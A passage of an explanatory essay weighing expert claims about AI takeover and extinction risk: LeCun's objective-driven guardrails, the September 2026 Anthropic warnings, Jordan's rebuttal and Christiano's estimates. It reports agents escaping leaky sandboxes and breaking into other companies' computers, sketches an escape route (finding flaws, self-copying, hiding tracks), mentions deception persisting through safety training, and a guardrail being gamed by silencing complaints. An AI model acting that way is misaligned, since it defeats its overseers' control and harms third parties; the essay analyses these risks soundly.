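Speaking in Seoul on 12 October, LeCun opposed calls to slow AI development. According to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he called an AI takeover science fiction and said current AI was not clever enough to control humanity. He also said developing AI was safer than building jets, as long as people set proper safety standards.

That last condition matters for the opinion question. In the *Fortune* interview, LeCun had said that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity and that their sandboxes, the sealed-off computer environments in which they test agents, are "leaky and horribly designed". Together, his statements imply that AI would be very safe under standards that many of the companies do not yet meet. Anyone who quotes the jet comparison as a verdict on the industry today leaves out the condition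 and so changes his claim.

### His reasons

Some of LeCun's reasons concern current systems. He thinks that large language models, which learn mainly from text, lack any real understanding of the physical world. The Decoder reports that he compares them with a child. A language model may train on about 30 trillion words, which would take a person half a million years to read. A four-year-old has taken in a similar amount of data through the eyes, and learned in a few months about gravity and that objects stay put when nobody is looking. Yet no robot can clear a dinner table. Brown University (2026) reports that in April 2026 LeCun called the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS".

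LeCun added in Seoul that current AI only reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development, and that companies can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. He told Forlini that the rogue agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that better isolation would have prevented the incidents.

His other reasons concern future systems, and he set them out most fully in March 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He expects progress to be gradual, so that nobody will suddenly discover the secret of superintelligence and switch it on. He thinks engineers will first build something about as clever as a cat or a parrot, learn to put guardrails on it, and work upwards from there.

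LeCun also thinks that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. He argues that humans, baboons and wolves have that desire because they are social species, while orangutans are almost as clever as we are and lack it. He also thinks engineers have every incentive to make AI submissive. If someone's system goes rogue anyway, he expects other people to have equally capable systems to use against it, a situation he describes as "my smart AI police against your rogue AI".

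The guardrails depend on a new design, which LeCun (2024) presented in a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI*, as a way to make AI "steerable and safe". While a language model composes its answer piece by piece, an objective-driven system would consider possible actions, predict their results, and choose the action that best satisfies an objective. The guardrails are part of the objective. In a simple version, T(*a*) measures how badly an action *a* performs the task, G(*a*) measures how badly it violates the guardrails, and the system picks the action with the lowest total, T(*a*) + G(*a*). If the penalty for disobeying people is high enough, the system will fail at its task rather than disobey.

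### Standing, field and trustworthiness

LeCun passes the expertise question as easily as Hinton does, but he has the same trouble with the field question. He is well qualified to discuss what language models lack and how a different system might choose its actions. But his case also assumes that companies will install good guardrails and that defenders will keep pace with attackers, which are forecasts about institutions. TechSpot reports that he said in 2023, "if you realize it's not safe you just don't build it". Economists and historians of industry know more than he does about whether companies behave that way. Bengio thinks they may not. Fortune (2026) reports him saying that OpenAI and Anthropic believe they have to stay at the frontier to do any good, and competition pushes them onwards.

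LeCun trespasses on other fields about as much as Hinton does. Hinton at least calls his figures gut feelings, whereas LeCun expresses almost complete confidence. If Ballantyne is right that trespassers should become much less sure of themselves, that advice applies more strongly to LeCun.

LeCun's financial interest is slight evidence against his trustworthiness. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop an alternative to language models, so he gains if investors believe that language models are a dead end. Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026) reports that in May 2026 he warned the public about chief executives with "a vested interest" in making their products seem powerful, and his own position calls for similar caution. But his opinion predates the company. Taylor's *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (2023) reports that he was already calling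 the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" in June 2023. None of this is a reason to doubt his sincerity.

### The evidence about today's systems

LeCun is probably right about how the rogue agents got out, but his explanation of why they did is less reassuring. If they were doing exactly what people had asked, then an agent can break into another company's computers while carrying out an assigned task, without any malfunction. Hinton worries about exactly this. Ma reports that he said in September that the main concern of present systems is to achieve whatever goal you give them, not our well-being. The two men describe the agents' behaviour in nearly the same way but disagree about whether people will manage to contain it.

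LeCun calls the incidents "preventable", meaning that competent engineers could have stopped them. But his lack of worry is justified only if engineers *will* stop such incidents as agents get better at finding holes. His low opinion of the labs' cybersecurity is a reason to doubt that they will. Forlini mentions an OpenAI safety researcher who shares that opinion and concludes from it that AI may do great harm.

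Current AI isn't clever enough to control humanity, but hardly anyone claims otherwise, and Hinton's estimate covers the next ten years. LeCun's conclusion has also stayed the same since 2023 while the systems have changed enormously, so it can't rest on the limits of any particular generation of systems.

The exceptions LeCun made in Seoul are more important than they sound. By late 2026 AI systems had settled mathematical questions that had been open for decades, and could finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. An AI system escaping human control would presumably start by finding flaws in other computers, copying itself and hiding its tracks, which is all software work and doesn't require the physical skill to clear a table. Physical skill matters more later, and LeCun has a point there, because a system that can't repair a power station still depends on the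 people who can.

His remark about fine-tuning raises a further problem, because in 2024 he told Fridman that critics were right to say that language models "are not controllable". The two remarks are compatible, since fine-tuning can make bad answers rarer without guaranteeing anything. But his reassurance in 2024 was that language models were too weak to be dangerous, and that the stronger systems that replaced them would have a controllable design. Language models have since become much stronger, at least in mathematics and software. Neither part of his reassurance now applies to them, and on his own account nobody can fully control them.

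### Two predictions and their outcome

LeCun deserves credit for one kind of forecast. He recalled in 2024 that people had been telling him for 12 to 15 years that human-level AI was just around the corner, and that he had said at the time, correctly, that they were wrong.

His record on language models is worse. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports his view that these models spend the same amount of computation on every response, however hard the question, and cannot think at length about difficult problems as people do. This is wrong about the leading models in late 2026, which work through long sequences of intermediate steps before they answer and spend more computation on harder questions. LeCun's reply is in effect the one he gave in Seoul, that mathematics and software are special cases and that a real understanding of the world still needs a new kind of system. He may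 be right about that, but someone who relied on his account of language models would not have expected their success in mathematics.

LeCun's other prediction is about the order in which abilities would arrive. In 2024 he expected systems with all the characteristics of human intelligence to start at the level of a cat and then improve steadily. Instead, the first to arrive were systems that can prove new theorems but still can't match a cat's grasp of the physical world. He could answer that these are not the kind of system he meant, and he did say in the same interview that intelligence consists of many separate skills and has no single scale. His point about separate skills is sound, but it weakens his prediction of steady improvement. If abilities arrive unevenly, engineers may encounter a dangerous one before they have practised on a harmless all-round system.

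It is too early to check LeCun's main forecast. In 2024 he said that human-level AI would take "at least a decade and probably much more", but Digital Watch reports that he hopes for it within five to ten years. The two forecasts overlap only at ten years, so his timetable has changed, as Hinton's has.

### The evidence about future systems

Nobody can test the guardrails of an unbuilt system, so the evidence here consists of arguments and analogies. LeCun's point about orangutans answers the claim that a clever machine must want to rule, but not Hinton's argument about subgoals, which does not depend on such a desire. Hinton's argument applies directly to an objective-driven system, because such a system searches for whatever action best satisfies its objective.

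LeCun has to answer that the guardrails will rule out the harmful options, which is hard to ensure. Suppose that engineers penalise a system for every public complaint. The system might find it easier to stop people from complaining than to stop annoying them. LeCun accepts that there will be no mathematical proof of safety and that faulty guardrails will sometimes cause unexpected behaviour. He expects engineers to correct these faults, as they improved the turbojet over decades until a two-engine airliner could fly halfway round the world.

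The turbojet is a good analogy for ordinary faults. When an engine failed, the accident was limited to one aircraft, and investigators learned from it. The analogy fails for any fault that would leave nobody able to correct it, which is the case Hinton and Bengio have in mind. LeCun calls it ridiculous to think that we would die if we got the design slightly wrong, mainly because he expects progress to be gradual. His argument requires enough time between one level of capability and the next for people to find the faults. Progress can be continuous and still be too fast for that, and he gives no evidence of how much time there will be.

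In 2024 LeCun told Fridman that AI needs no specific safety provisions, because a better system is a safer one. Aviation, however, also had regulators, and Digital Watch reports that LeCun credits aircraft safety to both careful engineering and regulation. That view is closer to what he said in Seoul and easier to defend.

### Who needs more evidence

A claim that extinction is nearly impossible is stronger than a claim that its probability is about 10 per cent, so it needs more evidence. Hinton's claim leaves a 90 per cent chance that AI does not cause extinction, while LeCun has to rule out almost every way that it could.

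LeCun's best defence is that several safeguards would all have to fail. Suppose there are three: the guardrails hold, a system that gets past them doesn't seek power, and other AI systems stop one that does. If each has a 90 per cent chance of working and they are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. Few people would worry about a risk that small, though it still matters when the outcome is extinction. But the safeguards may not be independent, because a company in a hurry might do all of its safety work badly. If the guardrails fail one time in ten, and each of the other safeguards then has only an even chance of working, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that near-certainty requires good evidence for each safeguard and also evidence that they won't fail together, which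 LeCun doesn't offer.

Even a modest probability needs justification. People can imagine countless ways for the world to end, and if they gave each a 10 per cent chance, the total would soon exceed 100 per cent. LeCun points to the Pessimist Archive, a website of old newspaper cuttings in which people blame jazz, comic books and other novelties for the troubles of their day. This history justifies some initial scepticism, but not very much, because the site collects fears that now look foolish, and nobody would survive to add a correct prediction of extinction.

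A better reply from LeCun's side is that whoever proposes costly restrictions should have to justify them. In 2023 he and the computer scientist Andrew Ng discussed a proposal to halt the training of the most powerful models for six months. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, Ng says that more work on safety would be more constructive than a blanket pause, and LeCun agrees. LeCun also thinks that restrictions are dangerous in themselves, because if governments restrict access to AI, a few companies will control most of what people read and hear. He told Fridman that this control was a much bigger danger than everything else.

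This reply is right about restrictions. People who want a pause should say what would be lost and why it would work. But the burden of justifying a policy is separate from the burden of supporting a factual claim. To oppose the pause, LeCun needs only an undercutter, namely that its supporters haven't made their case. His claim that there is nothing to worry about is a rebutter, which he must support. The policy question also doesn't depend on which outcome is more likely. A precaution with few drawbacks may be worth taking against a 1 per cent risk, while a ruinous one that probably won't work may not be worth taking against a 10 per cent risk.

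### The deadlock between the laureates

On the consistency question, critics of either side can name an eminent expert who disagrees. They can cite LeCun against Hinton, or Hinton and Bengio against LeCun. Bengio's view in November 2026 supplied the title of CBS News' *“We're racing towards huge dangers,” AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. These disagreements lead to the same deadlock as with Bob and Bill.

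An undecided question is not a finding that AI is safe. If Anyone Builds It argues that the disagreement shows the field is immature, since practically all the Manhattan Project's scientists would have agreed that a global nuclear war risked catastrophe, whereas the founders of modern AI can't agree about their own technology. In most fields immaturity is reassuring, because people can't build a dangerous technology they don't understand, but AI companies can train powerful systems without understanding how they work. This is a fair reason not to take comfort from the disagreement. But if nobody understands these systems well, that also counts against the site's very confident prediction of disaster.

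The laureates may disagree about less than it seems. *Fortune* reports that by January 2026 Bengio had become more hopeful that researchers could find a technical method for building safe AI. LeCun has long thought they could. Bengio adds that a safe method would not be enough, because someone could still misuse it for political ends. Much of their dispute is therefore about how companies and governments will behave, which a Turing Award does not qualify them to judge.

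### Goldman's five sources

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five possible sources of evidence for a layperson who has to choose between rival experts:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
- agreement from other experts
- assessments of the experts by people qualified to judge them, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
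- their track records

He distinguishes two senses of "expert". An expert in the weak sense knows the evidence and what the leading researchers make of it. An expert in the strong sense also has many true beliefs about the main questions. All three laureates may be experts on AI risk in the weak sense, but they can't all be right about it, and no award shows which of them is an expert in the strong sense.

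Credentials therefore do not settle this disagreement. All three men won the same prize for the same body of work, and neither that prize nor Hinton's Nobel Prize was for forecasting.

Agreement from other experts adds little further evidence. Two of the three laureates are worried, but LeCun has eminent support too. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, calls superintelligence a science-fiction term in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026). Goldman warns that a second expert's agreement counts only if that expert would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. In *When experts disagree*, Coady thinks Goldman's argument for this principle is faulty, but accepts that simply siding with the majority is often a bad idea.

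Evidence about experts' interests can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. LeCun has AMI Labs to promote, which gives a layperson some reason to discount his dismissal of language models. It is a weaker reason to discount his view of extinction, which he held before he had the company. Hinton, by contrast, gave up his job at Google. Bengio leads LawZero, an organisation that works on safe AI, and its work seems more urgent if people believe in the danger.

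The experts' arguments are more useful, although a layperson can't check most of the technical premises. Goldman suggests looking for what he calls dialectical superiority. An expert who keeps answering the other's points and gets no answer in return probably knows more. He adds that fluency is a poor guide, because people can buy coaching in it. By Goldman's test, LeCun does badly on one important point, since his remarks about wolves and orangutans don't address Hinton's argument about useful subgoals. He does better when he asks why defenders with equally good AI should lose, a question Hinton's argument leaves open. A reader who follows the exchange will learn where the experts disagree, but probably not who is right.

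Goldman thinks that track records may be the best source of evidence of all, because a layperson can check a prediction once its date arrives. In 2000, for example, very few people could say whether an eclipse would be visible from Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. Neither LeCun nor Hinton has a record of predicting catastrophes, but their other predictions about AI are of some help. LeCun underestimated language models, while Hinton overestimated how soon these and related systems would replace radiologists. The recent evidence therefore favours Hinton on what AI systems will be able to do, but gives LeCun some support on how quickly the world will change as a result.

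LeCun's explanation of the rogue agents will soon provide another test. If poor sandboxes were the whole problem, the incidents should stop once companies isolate their agents properly. If agents keep escaping from environments that good security engineers approved beforehand, he will have been wrong about something laypeople can check.

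## The September 2026 warnings from Anthropic and the question of who is an expert

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun now work outside the largest AI companies. In September 2026, several people who had worked inside one of them, Anthropic, said publicly that AI could kill everyone. People who cite these warnings argue that those who build the most powerful systems must know how dangerous the systems are. The question of who is an expert matters most here, because working at an AI company makes someone well informed about the company but not an authority on extinction.

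### The resignation and the reply

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday, 8 September. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic doing research on pretraining, the stage in which a new model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote on the social platform X, without giving a probability, that "the people building AI" sincerely think it could kill everyone before the decade is over. He said both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people and can design its own successors, and that neither was acting responsibly.

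Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they are under, though he did not call it fake. Researchers see the hazards and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Coxon also made a forecast, saying in a *Wall Street Journal* interview that To Vima republished that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already".

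Within a day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". His own estimate of the chance was more than 10 per cent within the next decade. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to solve it. The BBC later put this warning to Hinton.

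Hubinger also wrote that "the risk from present models is low", according to a Sky News report on Gaydio. He was worried about what happens when AI builds smarter versions of itself. The two estimates are consistent because one is about present models and the other is about future ones.

Two more Anthropic researchers supported Coxon. Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Samuel Marks, who leads a team that works on overseeing AI systems, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Marks was speaking in a personal capacity.

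### How headlines merged the statements

Coxon stated a belief without a number, and Hubinger gave a number for a period that runs to 2036. The body of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributes both statements correctly, but the headline attributes Hubinger's number to Coxon, drops the "more than" and changes the end date from 2036 to 2030. The change of date matters because a constant yearly risk that adds up to 10 per cent over ten years adds up to only about 4 per cent by the end of 2030. Hubinger would presumably put even less of the danger in those early years, since he thinks present models pose little risk.

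Other outlets made smaller changes. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* attributes Hubinger's phrase "AI could kill all humans" to Coxon. The headline of Forlini (2026), *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, turns Coxon's report of what other people believe into a claim of his own. Coxon probably agrees with them, but the two claims need different support. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the writer Cal Newport goes further and presents one employee's personal estimate as a threat from the company.

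### What an insider is in a position to know

Walton, Reed and Macagno's handbook has a separate scheme for witnesses, the argument from position to know. Botting (2018), in *Two Types of Argument from Position to Know*, sets it out roughly as follows:

- E is in a position to know about a subject that includes A.
- E asserts A.
- So A is true.

The scheme has only three critical questions. Is E in a position to know whether A is true? Is E an honest, trustworthy and reliable source? Did E assert A? In the handbook, the argument from expert opinion is a sub-type in which E is in a position to know because of expertise, while in other cases E only needs to have been present.

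Suppose a ship's cook eats with the engineers every evening and says they are frightened about the hull. She is in a position to know this even if she knows nothing about hulls. If she says the ship will sink, her word is worth no more than a passenger's. But her report of their fear can supply a premise for a second argument: the engineers are experts on hulls and they are frightened, so the hull may well be unsafe. This is an argument from expert opinion, and it raises all six questions about the engineers.

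The September warnings contain statements of both kinds.

| Statement | Scheme | Main question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon: AI's builders believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Position to know | Which builders has he heard say so? |
| Coxon: senior people are more fearful in private than in the press | Position to know | Who are they, and can anyone confirm it? |
| Coxon: things could be out of control by the end of next year | Expert opinion | Does his expertise cover such forecasts? |
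| Marks: more senior employees are more concerned | Position to know | How many of them does he know? |
| Hubinger: Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | Position to know | Would he know if it had one? |
| Hubinger: present models pose little risk | Expert opinion | What evidence does he have? |
| Hubinger: the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years is more than 10 per cent | Expert opinion | Is anyone an expert on this? |

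Coxon's main statement passes its test fairly easily. He worked among these people for three years, and three colleagues confirmed what he said. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) adds some outside support, as its journalists had talked to dozens of people in the two companies over several months and found them increasingly "spooked". The statement is also modest, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2 per cent believes that AI "could" kill us all, and "the people building AI" might mean most of them or only a few. Gizmodo reports that Coxon acknowledged he was revealing no secrets about what the industry's leaders believe.

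Coxon's charge that neither company acts responsibly is weaker than it sounds, at least as applied to Anthropic. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he was worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." This prediction about how companies behave under competition may well be right, but four months at Anthropic do not make him an authority on it. Forlini quotes the journalist Ian Krietzberg, who complains that Coxon's post contains only public information about the practices that concern him. An insider's word is most valuable when it includes something outsiders could not have found out, and Coxon offered very little of that kind.

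Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan is the most useful of these statements. He runs the team that would be expected to produce such a plan, so he would almost certainly know if one existed. The admission was also awkward for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. A listener can accept it without settling any question about extinction. It doesn't show that no plan is possible, or that superintelligence is near enough to need one soon.

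His estimate of more than 10 per cent is much harder to accept on his word. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that people who hear a percentage from the head of alignment science will assume it is an expert estimate, although no established field has a record of predicting extinction by AI. The objection is correct, and it applies to low estimates too. The newsletter Interconnects puts the probability of complete extinction so low that it "isn't worth discussing", without a better record to rely on. Interconnects does credit Hubinger with saying clearly that he meant the death of all humans, which many people who talk about existential risk do not. But GDN Online points out that he did not explain how AI would cause it, so listeners have no steps to examine.

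Botting offers a helpful rule for such cases, doubt-preservation, under which an expert's testimony cannot justify a stronger attitude in the listener than the expert expressed. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside an AI lab, "10 per cent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. If Hubinger meant it that way, a listener who treats the number as a measurement has more confidence in it than he does.

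The builders' shared belief could still be evidence about extinction, as the engineers' fear is evidence about the hull. But engineers have examined many hulls, including some that failed. AI researchers know a great deal about how capable their systems are, and they see models before the public does, but the later steps towards extinction are as far outside their field as they are outside Hinton's. The belief of a thousand researchers is therefore much stronger evidence that capabilities are growing alarmingly fast than it is for any particular probability of extinction.

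The size of the audience does not strengthen either argument. Lichtenberg reports that Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, while a nearly identical one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, drew 6.1 million. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call this kind of process an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep encountering it, and true warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones.

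### Jordan's objection

Michael I. Jordan, the machine learning pioneer on LeCun's side of the debate, replied in the French newspaper *Libération* on 4 October. He told Cerf that superintelligence was a science-fiction idea rather than an absurd one, and that talk about it becomes very harmful when it dominates public debate. He said that many of the young people who work at AI companies and then resign "aren't really engineers" but come from philosophy or the humanities. They are 25 and naive, he said, and have never worked at large companies that develop real products for real people.

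This is an expertise objection, and it relies on four signs: age, subject of study, engineering work and experience with products. These are reasonable to ask about, since an engineer who has spent twenty years keeping a payment system running knows how faults appear and how long they take to fix, and a recent graduate may not. But age and subject of study are indirect signs of expertise. Godden and Walton's checklist also includes peer-reviewed publications and standing among peers, and Jordan mentions neither when he dismisses the young researchers.

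Coxon fits the description only in part. He is young, but he studied mathematics and trained large models for a living, which most people would call engineering. Jordan doubts that OpenAI's and Anthropic's products are as important as the companies believe, but both companies are large and many people use their products.

The objection also doesn't undermine Coxon's main statement, which depends on access, not expertise. A 27-year-old can report what his colleagues say over lunch as accurately as a 70-year-old professor could. Jordan mocks the insider who says, "I'm on the inside, and I can see it," but a witness needs to be on the inside. His objection does apply to Coxon's forecast that things could be out of control by the end of next year. Three years of pretraining research give Coxon some basis for saying how fast models improve, but not for saying when institutions will lose control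 of them.

Hubinger hardly fits the description. He did not resign, and he leads a research team at a large company. He is also the first author of *Sleeper Agents* (2024), for which he and his colleagues trained language models to deceive and found that the deception persisted through safety training. He is an expert on alignment by the usual signs. Jordan could reply that alignment research is not real engineering. That would challenge the whole field, like the check for astrologers, and he would have to explain why repeatable experiments don't count. Gold's objection is far more damaging to Hubinger, because Gold can accept that he is an expert on alignment and still question whether his expertise extends to extinction.

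Youth also does not explain who is worried. If Marks is right, concern at these companies rises with seniority. Hinton and Bengio are not young either, and Jordan has to treat them separately. However, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they wanted to build AI more safely, so its most senior people may have been worried before they saw any of the evidence they now have, which could explain Marks's observation.

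Jordan makes a better point when he compares these young people to the crowd who met in Parisian cafés in the 1920s to talk about grand ideas. People who work, eat and socialise together may adopt a belief from one another. If so, a hundred of them who share it provide much less evidence than a hundred strangers who share it. This weakens the argument from the builders' belief whether or not the builders are good engineers, and it would apply equally to a department of sceptics.

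### Whether Jordan passes his own test

Jordan has outstanding credentials in machine learning. Cerf introduces him as a professor emeritus at Berkeley whom the journal *Science* described as the most influential computer scientist, and who now holds a chair at Inria, the French national institute for digital science. These are academic distinctions, but Jordan judges other people's expertise by different signs. A strict rule about subjects of study would count against him, because his first degree was in psychology and his doctorate in cognitive science. He also complains that Hinton has never created a company that offers real services to real people. Most professors haven't, and Jordan's own standing as an authority doesn't come from a company.

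If he relaxed the test to admit anyone with a distinguished research record, he would qualify, but so would Hinton and Bengio. He exempts Bengio because Bengio "takes action" on safety. That is a good reason to admire Bengio, but it isn't evidence that his view of the risk is more accurate than Hinton's.

The field question also applies to Jordan. His career qualifies him to criticise arguments about what learning systems can do, and he attacks one of Hinton's. According to Jordan, Hinton thinks that scientists have figured out how the brain works, can reproduce it in silicon and can then combine what all the copies learn. But Hinton's argument about copies does not depend on the first step, because identical networks could pool what they learn even if they worked nothing like a brain. On whether AI could cause extinction, Jordan is no more an expert than Hubinger is, and calling the claim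 "science fiction" is not evidence against it, since submarines and moon landings were once science fiction too.

Jordan is more credible when he judges engineering practice. He blames the attack on Hugging Face on bad engineering, and says chemical engineers would never have let explosions happen just to see how badly things could go. But he also says that OpenAI let the agents do whatever they wanted and encouraged them, while Marks, quoted by Nolan, says of the recent break-outs that "no one asked them to do this". What OpenAI's staff told the agents is a question of fact, best answered by someone who was there or has read the logs. Jordan works in Paris and Marks at Anthropic, so neither is obviously in that position.

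### Accusations about motive

Jordan also questions the trustworthiness of the young people who resign. He told Cerf that they know they will attract attention, and that it makes them feel virtuous and important. "They claim to be giving up money," he said, "but in reality, they already have their stock options." In Carneades, a charge like this is an exception, so it has no effect until the critic supports it.

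The part about money can be checked, and it is wrong about Coxon's shares in Anthropic. Axios reports that employees must stay for six months before their shares vest (become theirs to keep), and Coxon left after four. He still holds shares in OpenAI, which give him an interest in its success, but a post accusing the company of gambling with people's lives seems unlikely to serve that interest. Jordan was speaking of young people in general, and he may be right about others.

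The charge of seeking attention is harder to test. Coxon got attention and gave a series of interviews afterwards. But anyone who warns the public wants people to listen, and so does a professor who gives an interview to a national newspaper, so this motive cannot help a listener choose between them. For the charge to weaken Coxon's credibility, a critic would need more specific evidence, such as a message in which he admits that he exaggerated.

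Hubinger's case involves larger sums. His post came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and Axios reports that many people saw it as either a terrible blunder or calculated fear marketing. The suspicion of marketing has some basis, because a frightening product may look like a powerful one, but it doesn't fit parts of his post well. A marketing department might approve of a claim that the company's technology is immensely powerful, but it would be unlikely to add that the company has no plan for controlling it. Coxon also claims that executives tone down their fears for the press, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the fear were marketing. His word alone can't settle this, because critics doubt his motives too.

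LeCun similarly accuses Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of exaggerating the danger to keep control of the technology. Amodei does have an interest in warning about the danger. Axios mentions the critics' argument that AI companies invite regulation because it would benefit the dominant firms. But an interest in saying something is not evidence that the speaker disbelieves it. A fire-extinguisher salesman has an interest in warning people about fires and may also fear them. Good evidence for LeCun's charge would be a record of Amodei telling colleagues that the danger is small while telling governments that it is large.

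Even with such a record, the accusation would only be an undercutter. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is as great as Amodei says, or odds of 1 to 9. If the listener thinks Amodei is twice as likely to give the warning when it is true as when it is false, hearing it raises the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18 per cent. If the listener then learns that Amodei would have given the warning whether or not it was true, the likelihood ratio drops to 1 and the probability returns to 10 per cent. To lower it further, LeCun would need separate evidence about AI itself, or proof that Amodei is more likely to give warnings when the danger is small.

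A good motive is equally limited as evidence. NDTV's article suggests that the warnings become harder to dismiss each time someone gives up real money to make them. Coxon's lost shares are good evidence that he means what he says, which largely settles the question of his honesty. They are not evidence that he is right, since people have made far greater sacrifices for false beliefs.

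## Paul Christiano's takeover estimates and the question of what was said

Paul Christiano is an alignment researcher who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. He did this work at OpenAI, where he led alignment research until he left in 2021. He then founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center and later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model.

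Between September and November, Christiano gave several estimates of how likely humans are to lose control of AI. They cover different events and periods, and some are conditional. Journalists have often confused them, so the opinion question comes first here: what did he assert, and does it imply the claim others draw from it?

### His statements in September and November

Christiano made his most careful statement in writing, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (9 September 2026). He wrote that he now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In a footnote he put the risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three, and added that these were his subjective beliefs and did not come from a precise model.

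The two figures imply that he expected the danger to grow. If the chance of avoiding disaster is 96 per cent for the first year and 85 per cent for all three, then the chance of avoiding it in the last two years, after a safe first year, is 0.85 ÷ 0.96, or about 89 per cent. That is a risk of almost 6 per cent in each of those years, if the risk is the same in both, compared with 4 per cent in the first.

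On 9 November Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures, a public series that Hinton hosts in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) transcribes what Christiano called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He gave no number for "high", but said the risk would be "something like a coin flip" if people built AI "as quickly as we can, in the easiest way we can". He hoped governments would slow development, but thought the risk would remain "exceptionally high" even then. He also said that for most of the audience "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident".

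A week later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Christiano how likely an AI takeover was within 6 to 12 months. According to the transcript in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he answered that it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" over the next year, and significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development did not slow.

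| Statement | Event | Period | Condition | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (September) | Irreversible loss of control | 1 year | None | Considered estimate, in writing |
| 15% (September) | Irreversible loss of control | 3 years | None | Considered estimate, in writing |
| "High risk" (lecture) | Takeover | 3 years | None | Prepared statement without a number |
| "Coin flip" (lecture) | Takeover | 3 years | AI is built as fast and as easily as possible | Rough spoken estimate |
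| "Most likely reason" (lecture) | Death in an AI accident, for most of the audience | Their lifetimes | None stated | Remark comparing causes of death |
| "More like" 10% than 1% (podcast) | Takeover | 1 year | None | Rough spoken estimate |
| About 1 in 3 (podcast) | Superintelligence exists | 1 year | Development does not slow | Rough spoken estimate |

Christiano's podcast answer is less exact than it looks, because he was choosing between two orders of magnitude. Even his September figure of 4 per cent is "more like" 10 than 1 in terms of ratios, since 4 is four times 1 but 10 is only two and a half times 4. He had probably become more worried since then. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. But we can't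 conclude from his answer that his estimate had risen from 4 per cent to exactly 10.

### What the headlines lost

Reporters had already merged Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings in September, although Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, kept them apart. Christiano's statements were also conflated with other claims. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, cited his September statement as support for a warning of extinction, but the statement is about loss of control. The closest it comes to extinction is that "most people could die" if developers permanently lose control of a superintelligence.

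The headline of Wilkins (2026), *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, ends with "in One Year", and the article begins by suggesting that a coin toss may be our best odds of averting a takeover over the next year or so. Christiano's coin-flip estimate covered three years and assumed the fastest and most careless course. He thought people could get better odds by slowing down.

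Wilkins also quotes Christiano as saying there is a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year AI will stop people from living normally, because of death, enslavement or collateral damage. The accounts of the lectures by Wells and others don't contain this sentence. Until somebody finds it in the recording, the opinion question is unanswered and any argument from that figure is suspended. Even if the quotation is accurate, it isn't an estimate of death or enslavement alone, because it also counts collateral damage, which could include a long power cut.

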